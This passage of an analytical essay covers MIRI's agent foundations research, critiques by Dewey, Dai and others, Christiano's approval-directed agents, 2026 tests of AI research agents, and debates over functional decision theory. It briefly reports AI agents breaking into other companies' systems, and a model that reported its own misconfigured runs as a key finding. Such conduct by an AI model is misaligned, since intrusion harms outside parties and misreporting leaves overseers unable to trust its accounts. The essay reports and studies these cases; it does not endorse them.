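### MIRI's reply

Several reviewers made the more specific objection that real AI systems will rely on rules of thumb and rarely prove theorems, so obstacles that come from logic, such as Löb's theorem, may never affect them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", which made it the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. Soares added that using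 rules of thumb would not avoid the problem, because if they approximate a method that would fail, they will probably fail too.

This is a good defence of using a simplified model, but it leaves open whether the failures found in the model are the ones that matter for safety. One reviewer pointed out that a system could miss a whole class of patterns and still be safe, provided it was suitably unsure about what it could not prove. Soares agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not meet the same obstacles as proof, and observed that people manage to trust themselves most of the time.

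Soares attributed most of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to different views on how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and on whether basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first.

In 2017 Soares answered Dewey with an example from programming. In the early 1970s the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision seemed small, but it was still causing security holes decades later. Soares thought early mistakes in AI design could be similarly hard to undo, though he did not expect most of them to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that a team would easily see that its system was misaligned but be unable to work out how to align it. This is a serious answer to Dewey's point about early warnings,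 because a warning is of limited use to a team that doesn't know how to fix the problem.

### How Dewey's forecasts have fared

Dewey was largely right about applicability. The leading systems are neural networks that companies train on large amounts of data, and the theory of ideal agents has played little part in building or fixing them. Basic research also did not change which kind of AI came first, which counts against Soares on the second question.

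Companies now routinely use human demonstrations and ratings to turn language models into assistants, and Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team for a time (Filan 2021). But Dewey had a stricter method in mind, which was to train the reasoning itself to match steps that people would take or approve of, so that a harmful decision would require a whole series of approved steps. Current models learn much of their reasoning from rewards for correct final answers, which is closer to the approach Dewey contrasted with this one. The commercial success of human feedback therefore only partly supports Dewey's 75%.

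Early failures include AI agents that were breaking into other companies' systems by July 2026. In those incidents, the agents seem to have pursued a task by means their makers did not want, a problem that both Dewey and MIRI foresaw. Little about the incidents suggests a mistaken theory of counterfactuals.

### Christiano's case for deciding later

Christiano described one way to postpone the choice of a decision theory in *Approval directed agents*. An AI called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to do the rating, so the imagined Hugh can have hours to consider each decision, as well as assistants and powerful computers. Arthur can also advise on how to improve this overseer.

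If the makers of an AI that pursues a fixed goal give it a bad decision theory, or badly mistaken starting beliefs, it may never correct them. Arthur, by contrast, would change its own decision procedure whenever it expected Hugh to approve of the change, so its makers would not need the right theory in advance. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm with Arthur. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, and someone would notice.

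Hugh still needs a rule for giving ratings, and Christiano's own example shows that the choice of rule can change what Arthur does. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the other. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for staying put and −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses. The expected rating of crossing is now 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so Arthur stays put.

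The same thing happens with Newcomb's problem. If Hugh reasons causally, he will rate taking both boxes above taking one, and Arthur will take both. So Arthur's makers have left the choice of decision theory to the overseer rather than avoided it. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) distinguishes the question of which decision theory is right from that of how to implement a given theory in an AI, and both questions arise for Christiano's proposal.

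Leaving the choice to the overseer still helps, because a person can change their mind. It helps most when mistakes are easy to see and do little damage. It helps less in cases like the stock-trading agent and the virus, where the harm comes from what others expect the agent to do and may be done before anyone reconsiders.

A more basic worry on Christiano's list was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. Christiano was especially wary of searching for agents that behave well with little insight into how they work, because an agent that won approval in every test might not seek approval elsewhere. Christiano thought it unlikely that people would build advanced AI that way. The worry also applies to modern training, because it gives engineers so little insight into the result, even though it is not a blind search.

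Another difficulty is that people may understand too little of a far more intelligent system's decisions for their approval to be useful. In the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer compares asking people about such decisions to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner, but it knows too little about the move for its view to help. Christiano's answer would be to improve the overseer step by step along with the agent, which works only if each overseer can recognise a better one.

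### Dai's case against waiting

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, put several objections to Christiano in an online exchange about act-based agents. These agents, such as Arthur, choose each act by what their users would want. Christiano said people could build them without first answering hard philosophical questions, and would need an answer only when it directly affected a choice where an error would be very serious.

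Dai's first concern was that an AI dependent on people might lose to fully autonomous rivals in speed, creativity or war, in which case its safety would not help anyone for long. Christiano saw no reason to expect a serious disadvantage. People could give much of their guidance in advance, and even if they could not, oversight might reduce efficiency by less than 1%.

Christiano and Dai differed more over timing. Christiano's best guess, which he called "pretty wild", was that humanity could do many centuries' worth of thinking before it had to get any of these questions right. Dai asked what would happen if, before then, new technology let one group destroy civilisation, or win a decisive war and so fix the future according to its own idea of good. Dai also suggested that mistakes about such questions had already done harm. States had built large nuclear arsenals with too few safeguards,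 perhaps partly because they had a wrong view of how much to care about distant strangers and future people.

Christiano replied that better philosophy would have made nuclear war only very slightly less likely, and that other dangers from AI were more urgent and better established. Christiano guessed that these open questions might together make a 5% difference to how well things go over the next few hundred years of thinking, but called the estimate unstable. Christiano expected the economy to double five to ten times over two hundred years of thinking, growing 32 to 1,024 times larger, and accepted that technological change could eventually make philosophical errors catastrophic.

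Dai's preferred design was an AI that can find and correct its own philosophical errors, as people sometimes do. Ideally, people would first understand how they reason about philosophy and how they ought to. Under time pressure, they might have to train an AI on examples of human philosophical reasoning, which Dai thought was unlikely to work. They would also have trouble telling whether the training had succeeded, since philosophers seldom agree on the right answer.

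Christiano assumes in his timetable that thinking about such questions will keep up with technology. If AI speeds up engineering and mathematics much more than philosophy, people will face the dangerous choices after less reflection than he expected. What AI systems can do in 2026 therefore matters for Dai's argument as well as for the prospects of delegating these problems to them.

### Delegation and the evidence from 2026

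The case for delegating problems to AI systems has become very strong in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do (unless P = NP). The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models. Its Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

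Checking these proofs is much easier than understanding them. When OpenAI released the October results, almost nobody had understood any of the arguments. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results.

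AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders rejected both.

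The agents' ideas were often sensible, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the human authors'. But they dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model and software, nearly all the same failures recurred.

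Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, but other tests point the same way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on everyday work at the research group Epoch AI. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those needing judgement. One model set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

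These results may not last long. The leading models in that October test met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, still found that none of six models met the full standard for an employee on any task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of the mostly software-related tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which matters particularly for research that has no answer key.

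### Checkable answers and contested definitions

Moshkovitz's colleagues who care about what Aaronson calls "crisply-stated problems" now work alongside AI systems that can solve many of them. Decision theory and logical uncertainty include problems of this sort, such as proving whether a given algorithm meets a stated standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, or whether two programs will cooperate.

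Proof can also show that a list of requirements is impossible to satisfy. Conitzer presents a theorem by Ida Mattsson and colleagues about an AI assistant that gives the same advice whoever is asking. Suppose one user wants to know how to upset a coworker, and another wants to recognise the same tactics to resist them. The assistant cannot give the second user the greatest possible help without doing the same for the first. A computer could check a formal version of this argument, but not whether "the greatest possible help" is a sensible thing to want from an assistant.

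The origins of logical induction show how much of this research lies in choosing what to prove. Soares describes two earlier MIRI papers. The first paper's method assigned probabilities to mathematical claims in a way that respected known logical relations, so the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never added up to more than 1. The second's learned from patterns, and would come to treat a distant digit of pi as equally likely to be 3 or 5. Soares thought neither algorithm was particularly interesting on its own. MIRI became interested because the simple ways of achieving the two aims seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. A proof checker could have verified every theorem in both papers without anyone noticing that conflict. One reviewer called the significance of such results largely "a subjective question", and Soares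 agreed.

Logical counterfactuals are harder still to delegate, because there is no agreed statement to prove. An AI system could help by proposing definitions and working out what each one implies in thousands of cases. Such a search might find counterexamples like Soares and Fallenstein's example of the agent damaged by cosmic rays. Someone would still have to decide which implications are faults. Philosophers have agreed on the payoffs in Newcomb's problem since 1969 and still disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake. Researchers can measure which option a trained model prefers, but that would not resolve the disagreement.

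The 2014 agenda put the problem statement first, and current AI systems are least reliable at helping with that part. People can rely on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without reading it, because Subhash Khot had already stated the conjecture and they know what it means. They couldn't rely in the same way on a proof that a successor AI is trustworthy if an AI system had also supplied the definition of "trustworthy". A proof checker would accept a valid proof about a bad definition, so people would have to judge the definition themselves.

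## The case that functional decision theory is not well defined

Functional decision theory (FDT) requires an agent to work out what would happen if its decision procedure returned an output that it does not actually return. Nobody, including FDT's inventors, has given a general rule for doing this. Critics also say that FDT gives terrible advice in some cases where its answer seems clear. Defenders reply that rival theories have the same gap, and that the advice looks terrible only when judging single acts instead of policies.

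### The equation

In slightly simplified notation, Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in its model of the world, G is a graph of how those variables depend on one another, and x is what the agent has observed. V is the value of the outcome, and argmaxₐ picks the action a that maximizes the expression that follows. F(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's own model that stands for FDT's output on these same inputs. This self-reference is harmless because a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a data structure that accurately describes itself, and the agent does not need to know the value of F in advance.

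As in CDT, the do operator sets a variable and recomputes everything downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from F to both the agent's act and the prediction, so setting F to "one box" makes it 99% likely that the box is full.

A CDT agent that sees x updates its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent keeps its probabilities unchanged and uses x to determine which variable it sets. It therefore asks what its procedure should return on input x. This is why it still pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city.

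The difficulty is in specifying the graph G. CDT's graph contains only causal relations, and Judea Pearl has worked out in detail how to infer these from observation and experiment. FDT's graph must also show how logical facts bear on other things. Setting F to an output that FDT does not give is a logical counterfactual. This is a kind of counterpossible, a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote FDT with an operator called "true", which would update P to a scenario in which a given logical sentence holds, but they did not know how to define it. The equation above avoids the operator by taking G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

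They also tried changing the question to "What if I used a different decision function?" An agent can imagine that, but the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses. The agent must therefore also imagine every predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the original problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that relies on ordinary logic can go wrong. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is automatically true whenever A is false. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, describes an example of the resulting failure, called the five-and-ten problem.

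An agent that knows its own code and the rules of its small world must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

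1. Suppose that S has a proof that the agent can find. The agent then finds it and takes the $5.
2. In that case S is true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 is automatically true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning, which means that it proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □S → S also proves S.

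Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and the statement about the $10 is true only because the agent acts on it. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post by Jessica Taylor, describes these "spurious counterfactuals" as self-fulfilling certainty. The agent becomes sure of its action, infers that any other action would be terrible, and so does what it was sure it would do.

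Any observer would say that the agent would have got $10 if it had taken the $10. A theory of logical counterfactuals should give that answer and explain why it is right. FDT as written gives it only if someone supplies a graph in which taking the $10 leads to $10.

### Supposing the impossible

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed the FDT paper for a journal, doubted that anyone has a good model of what it means to suppose that FDT gives an output it does not give. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) starts from proofs by contradiction, where a mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, anything would follow from supposing an output that FDT does not give. For example, FDT recommends taking only one of Newcomb's boxes. If it recommended taking both, the opaque box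 would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities would be incoherent. While supposing something impossible, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic entails that the supposition is false, so the agent cannot coherently be certain of both. It is also unclear whether supposing a different output for FDT in one decision problem would change its outputs in the countless others it covers. If it would, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

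Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. People can also tell when others are predicting them and think sensibly about the consequences. An FDT agent needs only this narrower skill, rather than a complete theory of how to reason from impossible premises.

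The comparison with unproved conjectures does not help much because it concerns logical uncertainty, which ends when someone finds a proof, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it has proved something about its own choice. The appeal to human skill is better, since people can easily see what the $10 bill was worth, but that skill is most reliable in cases nobody disputes.

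In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek finds a way around the problem for most people. The number 7 could not have been 12, but the winning lottery number, which was 7, could have been. Similarly, a particular mathematical function could not have had a different output, but "the function I decide by" could have been a different function. An agent that does not know which function it uses can suppose that this function recommends one box without supposing anything impossible. Kocurek thinks this reading gives FDT's supporters the verdicts they want in the standard cases. Schwarz likewise asks why the agent should not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box.

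An agent cannot avoid the problem this way if it is certain which function it uses and remains certain while supposing that the function has a different output. Few people are ever in that position, but an AI system that can read its own source code might be. MIRI developed these theories with such systems in mind.

For those agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. We can describe an agent that uses "not" in a deviant way while using "not" normally ourselves, so the probabilities in our description still obey the usual laws. This answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence, but it leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that depends on context. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* likewise argues that modelling counterpossibles is not especially hard, but that FDT does not specify what depends on what when something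 changes. The remaining objection is therefore to G, the graph of these dependencies, which the equation takes as given.

### When two processes run the same algorithm

The moral philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there are any facts for such a graph to record. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the result. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators perform the same calculation. MacAskill holds that nothing in the machines themselves determines which calculation the foreign one performs.

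If that is right, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so does FDT's advice. Under most accounts of physical computation, the world also contains too many algorithms. Some process in the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

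A defender of FDT can reply that the two machines need not run the same algorithm. Perhaps learning one machine's output only has to reveal the other's for FDT to apply. Anyone who knows how the foreign calculator marks its numbers can work out one machine's answer from the other's, however they describe the computation.

That test is too broad, however. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that one's own procedure returns "both boxes" would be evidence of the gene, and so of an empty box. An agent that relied on this test would take one box, as would an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT). But FDT is meant to ignore correlations of this kind, as it does when it tells the agent in the smoking lesion problem to smoke. FDT's defenders need a relation broader than running the same algorithm but narrower than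 correlation.

MacAskill points out that many predictors would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. On the most natural reading, FDT counts this as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept that result. MacAskill thought the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

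Another problem is that FDT's advice can change abruptly. If a lesion-like process were gradually turned into something that resembles a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. CDT's advice can also jump, when a small change turns a correlate of the act into an effect of it. But we can often test by experiment whether one thing causes another, and no comparable test exists for subjunctive dependence.

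### Do the rival theories avoid the problem?

Demski agreed with MacAskill that these difficulties are serious, but replied that they affect other decision theories too and that FDT only makes them explicit. Demski added that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several related theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. Demski also argued that EDT has trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. This part of the reply is convincing, because once such an agent has proved which action it will take, EDT has no conditional probabilities for the others. The five-and-ten problem is much the same difficulty, but with proofs instead of probabilities.

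CDT has its own difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic. If someone had chosen differently, it seems that no law of nature would have been broken and that the universe would not have begun differently. Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that standard theories of counterfactuals must reject one of these claims, and that rejecting either causes trouble for CDT. Gallow offers a theory that keeps both. Schwarz discusses it in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced.

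Schwarz does not accept that CDT requires impossible suppositions, though. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, it can imagine a world in which its decision function also returns "one box". That world differs slightly from the real one but is possible. This works well for people. A deterministic program that knows its own code can also imagine having different code, but if another machine has copied or studied that code, the program must decide whether to imagine a change in that machine too. CDT already answers this question by holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, although FDT's supporters think the answer is wrong.

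Ordinary planning programs work without solving any of this. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) tells a story about a robot that launches pizzas between asteroids. The robot promises the shortest route but takes an hour, and a customer sues because another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that its programming made the other route logically impossible, so no accurate simulation of the whole station could include it. The customer wins with a simpler simulation that leaves out the robot and tracks only the pizza. Robots that try to plan with the full simulation end up simulating themselves running a simulation, which contains another, and so on until the program runs out of memory.

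The robot can plan the pizza's route with a simple simulation that leaves out its own planner, because nothing along the route depends on how the robot thinks. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on how the agent thinks, so the model has to include the planner. CDT and EDT therefore share FDT's difficulty when agents know a great deal about themselves, but CDT can handle everyday planning without the missing theory, while FDT needs it as soon as a predictor is involved.

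### A logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply part of the missing theory. It begins with Parfit's hitchhiker and a graph in which the answer to "does my algorithm pay?" influences whether the driver helps, and so whether the agent reaches the city. When the agent arrives, it has observed something downstream of its own choice, which cannot happen in an ordinary causal graph because the effects of an act lie in the future. An FDT agent therefore has to decide whether its do operator should erase what it knows about downstream events, a decision a CDT agent never faces.

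If the agent remembers that it is in the city, not paying saves it the fare of 1. If it first forgets everything that depends on its choice, not paying means being left in the desert, which is worth 0. Paying means a rescue worth 1,000 minus the fare, or 999, so it pays.

Whoever designs the operator must also decide whether to cut the arrows that lead into the agent's choice. CDT cuts them so that the agent doesn't treat its choice as evidence about the causes of that choice.

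| | Agent remembers downstream facts | Agent forgets downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows into the choice cut | Keeps the driver's money | Pays the driver, does not burn the $10 |
| Arrows into the choice left in place | Keeps the driver's money (this is EDT) | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

The $10 comes from a case called logical XOR blackmail, in which an agent has found a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether the agent dies. An agent that forgets downstream facts but leaves the arrows in place burns the money anyway, because burning it is correlated with survival. The post's tentative recipe cuts the arrows, but the post leaves open whether to do so and suggests that the kind of agent it describes might never face this situation.

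The agent still needs a graph. Statisticians can narrow down a causal graph by checking which variables are independent of each other when they hold certain others fixed. The post suggests doing the same with logical facts, using the probabilities of an agent that is still uncertain about them. This fails for facts the agent already knows, because a claim with probability 1 is independent of everything. The agent would have to use probabilities from before it knew those facts. A logical inductor revises its probabilities step by step, so its earlier steps could supply them.

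Another proposal does not require ignorance. It counts two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, an idea borrowed from information theory. If K(X) is the length of the shortest program that prints X, then X and Y share information when K(X) + K(Y) is greater than K(X, Y), the length of the shortest program that prints both. One reader objected that this can detect only positive dependence. It would miss cases where one fact makes another less likely, because having a proof of one claim never makes another claim harder to prove.

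The idea of forgetting has a precursor in *Clarifying logical counterfactuals*, which observes that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself and its surroundings usually has only one action consistent with what it knows. The agent has to erase some of that knowledge to have alternatives to compare, and logic alone does not determine how much.

*Operationalizing FDT* tells the agent to start with an intuitive guess at the graph, test it against the independence rules and revise it until it satisfies them. A full formalisation would have to do without the guess. Several graphs can also satisfy the same rules but give different predictions about what would happen if something changed. The critics asked where the graph comes from, and although the proposal gives FDT a way to use and test a graph, much of the graph still comes from intuition.

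Other cases remain open. In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss, and the agent pays only if it adds a separate commitment to do so. The post leaves open how to handle the smoking lesion problem, and even whether the situation is possible. The post also requires the agent never to update on its observations, so that it doesn't count its copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. An agent that treats waking as evidence of tails, and also treats its bet as settling the bets on both awakenings, would accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails.

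### Bomb

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that FDT gives a clear answer but disputes that answer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and left the box empty if she predicted Left. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its actions again.

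Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. Under FDT, it should take Left, because if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that someone certain of the outcome of every option should choose the option with the best outcome.

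FDT's policy of taking Left looks good when judged in advance. An agent that would take Left even after reading the note has one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death, while one that would take Right is sure to lose $100. Taking Left therefore has the lower expected loss unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

Demski defends this way of scoring the case, arguing that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite account of how agents come to be in it, and that the right test is how well an agent handles that whole process. MacAskill objected with an example in which someone expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Judged by their earlier beliefs, MacAskill said, they ought to choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answered that a policy can depend on information, so "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado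 regardless", even by the earlier beliefs. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb case, because the bomb case also involves a predictor that acts on the agent's policy.

The case as MacAskill wrote it also leaves unclear what the simulated agent saw, which a commenter asked about. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so even an agent following updateless decision theory would pay to take Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, posted in July 2026, removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, but the disagreement remains.

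Bomb differs from the charge that FDT is undefined, because a theory with no determinate content cannot recommend burning to death. Critics can still combine the two objections into a dilemma. Until someone completes FDT, it recommends nothing, and any completion that keeps its purpose will recommend burning to death in Bomb. Demski's reply concerns the second half of the dilemma, and works best for updateless decision theory, which can treat Bomb as an ordinary choice of policy without logical counterfactuals.

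### Is the richer agent the more rational one?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from the results its followers get. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Agents who follow CDT or EDT take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT agents leave the $1,000. Predictors who foresee these choices will almost always give the million to FDT agents and almost never to the others. Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and ask how a theory that a parent would want to hide from her could be correct.

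MacAskill replies that the best theory for a parent to want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, any parent would want her to follow a different theory. Schwarz points out that the comparison also depends on the situation the agents start in. Among agents who already see the million, those who take both boxes leave with more. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to compare theories across many decision problems without regard to how the agents got into them.

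Yudkowsky and Soares respond to cases like the burnings by comparing decision theories only on fair problems. A problem is fair, roughly, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. A predictor who rewarded only people who decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet would be unfair, because the reward would depend on how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they choose.

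Schwarz thinks the whole dispute is about what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often wins. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box. FDT wins reliably only if "depends" means what FDT says it means. The distinction between rewarding choices and rewarding methods is still useful because it rules out the burnings, but it does not provide a neutral way to judge between the theories.

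Schwarz's example, Procreation, makes FDT look bad without punishing anyone for using it. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, they probably would not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, whereas someone who followed CDT would refuse and live happily. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* recounts an objection from a defender who writes as Heighn, that the comparison is unfair because the case makes the father an FDT agent. That is a fair complaint about comparing the two theories, but the example also shows that an FDT agent may sacrifice its own welfare because of a choice someone else made long ago using the same procedure.

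### Acts and designs

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are accounts of which act is right, while FDT's supporters seem to ask which decision procedure would be best for an agent to have. Chess has a similar distinction, since checkmate determines who has won, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to character. It may then be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma but also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, because others can often tell what someone is like.

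MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) defines the object of choice as the output of one's decision algorithm across all its instances, which is broader than a single act but narrower than a whole character. This definition also explains why FDT's supporters resist MacAskill's division. They think a good procedure should recommend the acts that make it good. Even if FDT recommended its own use, that alone would not show that each act it recommends is rational.

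Someone building an AI has to ask which design to build, but that question does not lead directly to FDT. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has enough pride to prefer ruining a blackmailer to paying. Blackmailers would leave it alone, and it would cooperate with its twin because it wanted to. The drawback is that this changes the agent's values to fix a problem with how it makes decisions. MacAskill expects the best procedure to be a collection of shortcuts that resembles none of the three theories and depends on the agent's computing power and surroundings. Both views weaken the inference from "FDT agents do well" to "build an FDT agent".

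### A Newcomb problem someone could run

Much of this debate relies on unrealistic predictors. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) defends CDT with versions of Newcomb's problem that someone with enough money and "flexible ethical principles" could stage. The predictor sorts participants into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predicts their choices from records of what earlier members of each category did. EDT and CDT disagree even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time.

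The hard part is keeping participants from working out the prediction. A philosophy student who knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes can infer, before choosing, that the opaque box is empty. The boxes are then effectively transparent to her, and under either EDT or CDT she should take both. Neal therefore requires that participants know nothing that would change how accurate they expect the predictor to be, given their choice. A new student who has not heard her colleagues' opinions might meet this condition, if she doesn't think her background makes her unusual.

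Neal argues for taking both boxes in these realistic cases and hopes that the concrete detail will make the answer obvious. But Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require fully simulating a participant's thoughts, and on some views of consciousness the simulation would itself be a conscious person who could not tell it was one. A participant might therefore be the simulation, in which case choosing one box could cause the predictor to put in the million. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends one box as well. The argument works only if the simulated participant cares about what the real one wins.

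Neal's conclusions are closer to FDT's than they first appear. If MacAskill is right about predictors that rely on nationality, FDT also takes both boxes against Neal's predictor, and it takes one against a simulation. The theories would still disagree in Bomb, and whenever an agent can be sure that it is not the simulation. Neal's staged experiment shows that Newcomb's problem could happen, but it will not settle which choice is rational, because a supporter of EDT can point out that participants who take one box leave richer on average.

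### Scoring a whole population

Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander represents the world as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes and a random term. An agent is one set of values for the random terms. Sjölander scores a decision theory by imagining that everyone in the population is made to follow it, perhaps through education, and calculating how well they do.

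This measure resolves the smoking lesion problem. People with the lesion are more likely to smoke and to get cancer, so without any intervention, non-smokers are healthier on average. But making everyone follow EDT would not remove any lesions. If smoking itself is harmless, the population would have just as much cancer and less pleasure. EDT's apparent advantage comes from comparing smokers with non-smokers, who are less likely to have the lesion in the first place.

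Sjölander also proposes a new rule, personal decision theory, under which agents choose the act that they estimate would turn out best for them in particular. Under certain assumptions, it is the best possible rule by this measure. Such an agent might know, for example, that it enjoys smoking more than most people do.

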